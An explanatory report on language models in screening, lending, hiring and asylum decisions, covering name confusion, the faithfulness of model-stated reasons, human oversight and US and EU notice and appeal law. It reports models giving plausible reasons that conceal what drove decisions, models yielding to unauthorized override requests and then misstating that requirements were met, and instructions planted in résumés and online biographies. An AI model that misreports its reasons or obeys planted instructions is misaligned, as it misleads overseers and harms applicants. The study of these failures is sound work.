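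The system searches Google for the customer's name, downloads the top ten results and picks out the relevant passages. A language model then scores each document from 0 to 1 on three points: whether it describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activities are. Finally, the model combines the evidence into an overall risk score and writes an explanation.

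Chernakov and colleagues tested three models on four groups of people. Average risk scores were 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions, about 0.17 for people on regulators' watchlists, 0.06 to 0.09 for politically exposed persons, and below 0.03 for computer science researchers. The averages separate the groups clearly, but they don't show how many innocent people a bank would flag at a given cutoff.

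The test also left out the hardest cases, such as an ordinary customer who has hardly any presence online and shares a name with someone notorious. By contrast, a search for a sanctioned person will often find reports of the sanctions, and a search for a prolific researcher will mostly find that researcher's own work.

Suppose a nurse named Daniel Marsh applies for an account, and all ten results are about a convicted fraudster with the same name. The system checks identity by asking whether the document describes "a person named" Daniel Marsh, so the correct answer is yes every time. The model then scores the fraudster's crimes as if they were the nurse's. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the system may confuse people who share a name, though it can accept extra details such as a date of birth. It would be safer to ask whether the article's details fit this customer, and to let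 the model answer that it can't tell. If the bank refuses the nurse anyway, he needs to know which article it relied on (see "Rights to notice, reasons and appeal").

The system can also miss guilty people. It covers only English-language sources, and a relevant article may rank below the top ten or spell the person's name differently. It also gives old and recent reports the same weight.

More background text can help a model tell people apart. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes two near-identical records for deputy members of Austrian municipal councils, which had a similarity score of 0.97. The model detected that one served in the village of Schlins and the other in the village of Schruns. OpenSanctions has one model propose a decision and another look for reasons to reject it, and a person reviews the records if the models disagree. Kim and colleagues found that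 different models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The text a chatbot reads about a customer can skew its answer. OpenSanctions warns that someone could plant instructions to a model in an online biography, for example by stating that a minister has never laundered money. A bank's internal notes may contain useful detail about a customer, but also staff members' opinions and prejudices.

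### Asking a chatbot from memory

In all these tests, the models received the names to compare, the list entry or the retrieved articles. Simply asking a chatbot whether someone is under sanctions is a different and weaker procedure. There seems to be no published test of how often chatbots answer this question correctly from memory, but research on models' memory gives little reason to trust the answers.

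A model's internal knowledge stops changing when its training ends. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on invented answers, points out that models can therefore give outdated facts. Models are also especially prone to invent answers about subjects that appear rarely in their training text, which probably include most people on sanctions lists.

Sanctions lists can gain and lose names within weeks. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in March that OFAC had removed several people, including three Malians listed for links to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. On February 24, OFAC had added a Russian broker of hacking tools and his company. A model trained in January and asked in March could wrongly flag the Malians and miss the broker. By contrast, OpenSanctions updates the data for its *Screening API service* four times a day.

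Even a chatbot that had memorized the current list could not tell from the name alone whether a customer called Khalid Mehmood was either of the listed men. A chatbot with web search can look up a recent list, but the employee still has to supply the customer's details and confirm which list it checked. The bank also needs a record of the search, because it can't rely on a "no match" answer if the chatbot never opened the right list.

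## Stated reasons and human reviewers

When Qwen3.8 Flash Next wrongly cleared sanctions alerts in Huyut's test, its written reasons usually contradicted its decision, so a reader could have caught most of these mistakes. Organisations often cite such reasons as a safeguard, along with a human reviewer who can overrule the model. But a reason can read well and agree with the file while leaving out what decided the case, and reviewers often follow a model's recommendation even when it is biased.

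### One refused loan

A stated reason is plausible if it could justify the decision, accurate if it matches the file, and faithful if it reports what led the model to the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

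Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a fictional loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude's stated reason for refusing one was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts, and neither answer cited religion.

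The stated reason for the refusal is plausible, because lenders often refuse people with high debts, and accurate, because the debts are in the file. But it isn't faithful, because the approved application had the same debts, so they can't explain why the decisions differed. A compliance officer who saw only the refused application couldn't tell that the stated reason was unfaithful.

A single pair could differ by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues made the same kind of edit to 2,500 applications. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

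They found this effect with an automated search. They used one model to suggest features that might influence a decision and to edit each file to add or remove them. They then checked whether the decisions changed and whether the tested model's written reasoning mentioned the feature. They tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In lending, five of the seven favoured women, usually without mentioning gender, and two Gemma models favoured formally written applications. The unmentioned effects in lending ranged from 1.5 to 6 points.

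In tests where the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and hide it, the search detected 85% of the biases. Its results are still only leads for an auditor, because an edit can change more than the intended feature and an uncited factor may be legitimate.

Mentioning a factor in a response doesn't show whether it affected the decision. For one race-related feature, race was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes described the applicant's background as irrelevant, but only a comparison of verdicts across backgrounds can show whether that was true.

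### How far to trust a model's account of itself

Researchers have questioned models' explanations of their own answers since at least 2023. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper that reviews this work, argues that the explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and points out that asking for one may change the decision. Karvonen and Marks saw this in hiring, where some models' racial gap disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning before answering. An employer that normally asks a model for only a "yes" or "no" therefore can't learn how the model made those decisions by asking it to explain a sample of them.

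*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often and increasingly changed the evidence that people would have pointed to. But one prompt that guided the models with a rationale made the edits look more human while changing fewer decisions. A developer who revises a prompt until the reasons sound right could therefore make them less faithful to how the model decides.

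Explanations can also be useful without being fully faithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanation of the original answer. That could help a deployer learn how a system generally behaves, but a refused applicant needs the explanation to be right about their own case.

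### True reasons that don't help the applicant

Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are based on how the model's score changes when it is given only part of the file.

Sufficiency = (score on the whole file) − (score on the cited facts alone)

Comprehensiveness = (score on the whole file) − (score without the cited facts)

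A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the cited facts are enough to produce the decision, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the decision depends on them. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has high debts and a short work history, either of which would have been enough for a refusal, and the stated reason is the debts.

| What the model sees | Probability of refusal |
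|---|---|
| The whole file | 0.90 |
| Only the debts | 0.88 |
| Everything except the debts | 0.87 |

The explanation scores very well on sufficiency (0.02) but very poorly on comprehensiveness (0.03). Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what to change would learn little from the sufficiency figure, because they would be refused again even after paying off the debts.

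*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how often this happens, using seven sets of exact rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Software applied the rules, and 20 language models only had to explain the refusals. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which ruled them out. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that their assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, the housing agency would still refuse them because of the home.

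Let C be the set of facts that an explanation cites and the applicant can change. If there are k separate grounds for refusal, each resting on a set of facts R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ, then acting on the explanation can lead to approval only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every ground. For the family, R₁ is the assets and R₂ is the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails.

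Most leading models met this condition when a refusal had several grounds. The five strongest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, met it in 92% to 99% of such cases. Eleven small models with downloadable weights did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more grounds, even the strongest group averaged only 84%. The cases were artificial and the rules simplified, so these figures do not measure how often real refusal letters fail.

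A deployer can have a second model check the explanations, but the usefulness of the check depends heavily on the question the model is asked. Three models rated whether the stated reasons were correct. They gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, but their ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When Arunkumar V asked instead whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B, but was only 0.67 for Qwen3.8 27B.

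Adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate by 14 to 61 points for the 14 models with the most room to improve. Specific advice was less dependable. When 13 models wrote to the applicant directly, making the suggested changes exactly as written would have led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

Lenders can avoid some of these problems by using the language model only to write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which a fitted model put an applicant's credit risk at 70%, above the 25% limit. A method called SHAP, which divides a score among the facts that went into it, identified the length of the loan as the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned this into a letter, and a check found that it had the right factors in the right order. The letter also suggested asking for a loan of about 18 months. Before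 sending it, the lender could rerun the fitted model with that loan length to see whether the applicant would pass.

### Reasons that change with the verdict

Model-written reasons can also become inaccurate when someone pressures the model to change its decision. Roy and colleagues tested this kind of pressure by having unauthorized users ask four models to override the hiring rules, for example by dropping a mandatory qualification and shortlisting the candidate. When the prompt didn't specify who could change the rules, the models complied 65% of the time. Stating that no user could change them, or listing who could, reduced this to 6%. The researchers also hid instructions for the model inside résumés.

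They then compared each model's reasons with and without the improper request, in 2,191 cases where the original decision was the opposite of the one requested. The model reversed its decision in 93 cases, and its justification had a new problem in all of them. For example, one model moved a candidate from rejected to shortlisted and changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met", although the résumé hadn't changed. Among the 2,098 unchanged decisions, only eight (0.4%) had a new justification problem.

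A reviewer could in principle have caught all 93 reversals by comparing the reasons with the résumé and the permissions. One who read only the model's record might have noticed no problem, since the record could show a candidate who met the requirements and a decision to shortlist her. The eight other cases show that a model can resist an improper request and still write a faulty assessment. Roy and colleagues checked whether the reasons were accurate, but not whether they were faithful to the model's internal reasoning.

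Some requests to override a rule are legitimate. Suppose an HR administrator who has the authority to make exceptions decides to interview a backend engineer even though her résumé shows no SQL experience. The system could record this in two ways:

| Record | SQL requirement | Exception | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Met | None | Shortlist |
| Correct | Not met | Waived by the HR administrator | Shortlist |

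The engineer gets an interview either way. But with the misleading record, a reviewer can't tell whether she knows SQL, whether someone made an exception for her or whether the model made a mistake. Her future manager might give her database work she can't do. If another candidate without SQL complains about being rejected, the employer won't be able to find and explain the exception. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend storing the evidence, the findings on each qualification, any authorised exceptions and the decision separately.

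### How recommendations change people's choices

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on résumé reviewers. Participants recruited online chose three of five candidates for an interview. Each set contained two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates with similar qualifications, plus one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes per set. They saw one set without AI recommendations, and three in which simulated recommendations favoured neither group, favoured one moderately, or included only candidates from one group.

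The analysis covered 528 participants and 1,526 sets for 16 jobs. Because participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, they always chose more from one group than the other. The table shows the results for eight well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | AI's rate of favouring White candidates | Participants' rate of favouring White candidates |
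|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no clear racial preference without the AI's recommendations, but they copied moderate biases in them almost exactly and resisted extreme ones only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. Rating the recommendations as poor didn't fully protect participants from their influence. For well-paid jobs, participants who did so were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

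The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. The study therefore doesn't show that people will accept a bad candidate because a model recommends one. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, though experience made no detectable difference. The moderate bias came from résumé rankings by real embedding models, and the extreme bias was hypothetical.

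A reviewer also can't easily detect this kind of bias from one shortlist. Choosing two White candidates and one Black candidate is unremarkable when all three are qualified. The pattern appears only when someone counts the choices across many shortlists, and an individual reviewer may never see that many.

Professionals did not do much better in an earlier experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some got advice from a model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, some got advice from a model that ignored both, and some got no advice. The models were random forests trained for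 the task, not chatbots.

Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. They did so even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and even though the screen showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted for or against an applicant. They may have had a practical motive, because they earned more when their chosen applicant performed well.

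The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Before choosing, Germans had tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians that they preferred Italians. They could overrule the fair model to suit those preferences. Letting people overrule a model can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it. In its summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

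### AI summaries in asylum cases

A model can influence a reviewer without recommending anything. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers for the caseworkers who decide their claims, because the transcripts can be more than 50 pages long. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024, with records of 334 cases that used the tool and 95 that did not.

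With the summaries, caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. The evaluation calls this a 32% saving, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Internal quality checks on a sample of cases found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool. But technical specialists had already checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilots can't show what caseworkers would have done with the faulty ones.

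The caseworkers interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. Such statements may be unreliable, since the opinions Wilson's participants had of the recommendations didn't always match their behaviour. In a survey after the first pilot, 23% of respondents said they weren't fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people took part.

The summaries also didn't show where each point appeared in the transcript. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage, and some said this reduced the time they saved. Omissions are harder to notice. If an asylum seeker mentions a threat and the summary leaves it out, nothing in the summary prompts the caseworker to look for it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could not reliably identify which case notes were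 relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that the Home Office fully introduced the summaries in April 2026. Their briefing calls for the government to suspend the tool, and Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group. They object that caseworkers don't have to check the summaries against the original material. In an answer from the same month, on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document.

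Both statements can be true. Caseworkers can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line, and those who read the summary first may pay less attention to what it omits. If part of the 23 minutes saved comes from less careful reading, the time saving weakens the safeguard. The Home Office could test this by giving caseworkers some summaries with known omissions and checking whether they notice.

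### When review works

The clearest evidence that people can catch a model's errors comes from the asylum pilots. The specialists' specific job was to check summaries for accuracy, and they could keep a bad summary out of use. The evaluation doesn't report how many errors they missed.

Roy and colleagues list similar conditions for human review: access to the source evidence, a defined checking task and the authority to act on discrepancies. Reviewers also need enough time, and the organisation has to measure how often they overrule the model. These conditions are sensible, but few studies have tested them one by one. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether better assessment records help reviewers find mistakes.

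Access to the file is the most basic condition. Without it, a reviewer of the VA contracts could not have seen that the model was wrong about the ceiling lifts. It helps if the model's record cites the exact passage, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. The Home Office's other asylum tool, which finds government information on conditions in an applicant's country, gives references, and caseworkers must open the full document.

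"Review this shortlist" is a poor instruction because the reviewer can simply approve anything that looks reasonable. "Check whether the résumé shows each required qualification, and mark the line where it does" is better because someone else can verify the answer. Participants in Gaudeul's study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that ambiguous cases still need human judgement. A lender can define which cases count as ambiguous and send those to its most experienced underwriters.

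A careful check takes time that the model was supposed to save. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate. At that rate, a recruiter could review 1,000 applications in about 17 hours, while a five-minute check of each would take about 83 hours. An employer that can't spare that time could have people check all rejections near the cutoff and a random sample of the rest, but it should not then claim that a person reviewed every decision.

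Reviewers also need real authority. McDonald formally headed the NEH, but DOGE overrode his objections. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Less direct pressure matters too. A reviewer who has to meet a daily quota, or who must justify disagreeing with the model but not agreeing with it, has a strong reason to accept its answer.

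Good review also depends on the quality of the model's help and on how the system uses people. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on US food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. In the TikTok Pay study, experts answered the model's questions about difficult cases instead of approving a long list of finished decisions.

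The override rate is the share of the model's decisions that reviewers change. If it is close to zero, as it apparently was when Fox used ChatGPT, either the model is excellent or the reviewers aren't checking. The VA promised that experts would vet its contract list, but without the override rate, outsiders can't tell how much difference the vetting made.

A higher rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 60 wrong. Two reviewers each overrule it 50 times.

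| Reviewer | Model's errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the files carefully | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Overrules at random | 3 | 47 | 104 |

Two reviewers can each override 5% of the model's decisions, but the careful one halves the number of errors and the other makes the results much worse. To tell them apart, the deployer has to know the right answer for at least some files. It can mix cases the model is known to have got right or wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. It should also compare overrides across groups of applicants, because a reviewer who corrects the model only in favour of some groups adds a bias that the model's test results won't show.

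## Rights to notice, reasons and appeal

People can often spot mistakes that a reviewer missed in decisions about them. A refused borrower knows her own income, and Daniel Marsh, the nurse in the earlier example, knows that he has never committed fraud. To object, they need to know that a model was used and what it relied on, and someone has to be willing to look at the case again. US and EU law provide some of these protections, but they vary by place and type of decision, and several of the newest start in 2027.

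| What the person can demand | Job applications | Credit | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | New York City since July 2023; Illinois since January 2026; Colorado and California from January 2027; EU since 2018 for fully automated decisions, December 2027 for others | Colorado and California from January 2027; EU as for job applications | EU since 2018 for fully automated decisions; exempt in Colorado |
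| Reasons afterwards | Colorado from January 2027; EU since 2018 for fully automated decisions, December 2027 at the latest for others | US federal law since the 1970s; Colorado and EU as for job applications | EU from July 2027, except for suspicion reports; exempt in Colorado |
| Correction of data | US federal law for background reports; Colorado from January 2027; EU since 2018 | US federal law for credit reports; Colorado and EU as for job applications | US federal law for reports from outside agencies; EU since 2018 |
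| Human reconsideration | EU since 2018 for fully automated decisions; Colorado and California from January 2027 | As for job applications | EU since 2018 for fully automated decisions, July 2027 for others |

### How much of the decision the model has to make

Many of these rights apply only if the model contributed enough to the decision. Suppose an employer's chatbot scores 200 applicants, and a recruiter glances at the ten highest-scoring résumés and invites all ten people to interviews.

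In Colorado, the rejected applicants would have rights under the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The bill applies when a system's output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

California's rules are narrower. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only glances at the résumés probably doesn't meet this standard, so the rules would apply to her employer. They would not apply if she studied the résumés properly, but rejected applicants can't tell which she did. California also excludes most smaller businesses, while Colorado does not.

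Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents.

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no one to ask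 for an explanation, because the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who routinely follows a chatbot's scores, although the ruling concerned a score from a separate company.

US federal credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons, whether a person, a scorecard or a chatbot made the decision.

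Applicants can rarely prove how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. Colorado's attorney general, who is writing rules under the new law, has proposed a presumption to address this. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), an October draft presumes that an output influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

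Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the draft confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the model. That can happen, but a reviewer who copies the model will also agree with it, and participants in Wilson's hiring experiment mostly followed the recommendations they saw. The employer can keep the reviewer's notes, so it is better placed than the applicant to show how the reviewer reached the decision.

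Colorado's law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a model's summary omits a candidate's SQL experience, she could lose the job as a result and have no right to learn about it. The law also excludes general chatbots, but only if nobody configured or intended them for use in a consequential decision and their terms of use prohibit that use. On a plain reading, this exclusion doesn't help an employer whose recruiter asks an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants.

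### Notice before the decision

New York City was early to require notice in hiring. Employers there must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. They also need a bias audit of the tool (see "How to audit a model in its decision process"). Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants if the employer uses AI in recruitment or hiring.

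Colorado will require deployers to give clear notice before a covered system influences a decision about hiring, lending or several other important matters. They can do this with a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form. They must disclose in the notice that they use such a system and explain how to get more information.

California requires a more detailed notice. It must list the kinds of personal information that affect the output and explain how the business uses the output, what part a person plays in the decision, and what the alternative process is for people who opt out. Separate California regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years.

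In the EU, the GDPR already requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires deployers of these systems to inform people even when the system only assists with a decision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments passed this year postponed the obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

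Systems already on the market by the new date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool outside the rules for years. That may be harder with a chatbot, because suppliers often replace their models. It is not yet clear, however, when a new model counts as a substantial modification.

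An employer can't give applicants truthful notice if it doesn't know that a recruiter is using a chatbot. Colorado applicants will also be able to ask for the system's name, developer and version number, so the deployer has to record the version at the time of each decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires them to send an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must either state the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

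A lender can't satisfy Regulation B's requirement to give reasons by writing that an applicant didn't meet its internal standards or scored too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a main reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a decision relies at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit history or a background check from an outside agency. The lender must name the agency, disclose any credit score it used, and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. An employer must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. But the act normally doesn't cover an employer's own chatbot reading a résumé the applicant sent in, because no outside agency supplied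 a report. Federal law therefore gives most rejected job applicants no right to reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It also said that a lender can't just choose the closest item on the sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and it is uncertain whether the circulars still stand, so a lender should check their status before citing them. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars were withdrawn.

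A lender that asks a chatbot for a decision has only the chatbot's explanation of it, which may leave out what decided the case (see "Stated reasons and human reviewers"). A lender that copies this explanation into the notice without testing it doesn't know whether the notice is true.

### The April 2026 change to Regulation B

In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, known as disparate impact. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and states that ECOA does not include this test.

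According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, applicants now have to prove that the lender intentionally treated people differently. Neutral criteria still count as discrimination if someone designed or applied them as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic in order to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

The section on adverse action notices is unchanged, so lenders owe the same reasons as before. But one borrower's notice can't show the kind of pattern that disparate-impact claims were meant to address. In Bowen's experiment, for example, GPT-4 Turbo suggested slightly higher interest rates when an application named a city with a high share of Black residents. Even if researchers found that pattern across thousands of loans, it might not prove that the lender intended it. It is unclear how courts would apply the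 new wording if a chatbot reacts to names or places in a way that nobody at the lender intended.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns that lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under state lending laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. So the same chatbot could expose a lender to a federal disparate-impact claim over a home loan but not over a car loan.

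NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the bureau has misread ECOA. It points out that regulators and courts accepted disparate impact for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the act several times without removing it. The bureau answers that Regulation B must match the wording of the act, however long people have relied on the old interpretation. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

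### Explanations in Colorado and the EU

Colorado will extend the idea of an adverse action notice well beyond credit. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the types and sources of personal data used. Unfavourable decisions include refusals and significantly worse terms, such as a higher price.

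The statute doesn't explicitly require the deployer to give its main reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added this requirement. Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal policies would not. If an employer inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and location and rejected her because of it, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it.

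The draft also requires deployers to disclose scores. In one example, a landlord charges a larger deposit because a tenant's predicted risk of damaging the property is 82 out of 100. The landlord could accurately report that a chatbot produced this number, but the tenant might mistake it for a measured probability.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that a deployer would break the proposed rules if it could not give the main reasons for a system's unfavourable result. If the supplier could not provide them either, employers could no longer use its tool for decisions in Colorado. This would be a serious obstacle for unmodified chatbots. However, the attorney general has since revised the draft, and the rules were still not final at the public hearing on October 26.

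Lenders may be able to send one notice to satisfy both federal and Colorado law, because Colorado accepts a federal adverse action notice that also meets the state's requirements. In its *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), the American Financial Services Association welcomes the August draft for specifying what such a combined notice must contain.

In the EU, people affected by a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling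 her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

This ruling suits chatbots reasonably well because a deployer can change a fact in an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes. A list of the model's billions of numerical weights would not explain the decision to the applicant.

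The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a person made the final choice. It is unclear when this right takes effect. The delay to December 2027 may not apply to it directly, because it is in a different chapter of the act from the postponed obligations. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are in the postponed chapter. Anyone who demands an explanation before December 2027 will be relying on an untested reading of the law.

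### Testing a reason before sending it

A deployer can check a chatbot's stated reason for a decision by changing the relevant facts and rerunning the decision. Suppose a chatbot refuses a car loan, citing the applicant's debts. The lender could change the debts in a copy of the file, then run each version 20 times with the same model and prompt.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
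| As submitted | 19 |
| Lower debts | 3 |
| Two more years in the current job | 18 |
| Address removed | 19 |

The debts clearly affected the outcome, and there is no sign that the job history or address did. The lender can truthfully cite the debts, although it should also check for other grounds that would lead to refusal on their own. If removing the address had cut the refusals to 8, the lender would have found a reason that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, and possibly discrimination.

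Now suppose the chatbot refuses the original file in only 11 of 20 runs. The applicant's debts may have made a refusal more likely, but she was refused partly by chance, since the same file could easily have been approved. Adverse action notices have no standard phrase for this, and a letter that cited only the debts would be misleading. The lender should treat the result as undecided and send the file to an underwriter.

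All this testing is unnecessary if the organisation decides by a written rule and uses the model only to read the documents. If the lender in the earlier example refused the applicant because her payments would exceed 40% of her verified income, she could check the figures, and anyone could repeat the calculation years later, even after the supplier had retired the model.

### When a bank can't give its reasons

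Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities. US law prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has filed such a report, and EU law has a similar ban. A customer who knew about the report could move the money, warn others or destroy evidence before investigators acted.

This secrecy also affects customers nobody suspects. If a bank explained every refusal except those connected with a report, customers who got no explanation could infer that they had been reported. The safest course for the bank is to send every customer it refuses the same vague letter, which tells the nurse no more than it would tell a real money launderer.

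The ban keeps the report secret, though, and a bank can refuse a customer without filing one. If the bank refused the nurse because of news articles about his namesake and filed no report, the ban would not stop it from telling him which articles it had relied on. The bank could also avoid the problem by asking for his date of birth and previous addresses before deciding. Banks ordinarily ask new customers for these details, so the questions would reveal nothing about a report.

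Banks in the EU will have to explain more of these decisions from July 2027. According to Huyut, Article 76(5) of the new anti-money-laundering regulation lets a bank use AI in customer checks only if there is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to make the checks stricter or lighter. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report.

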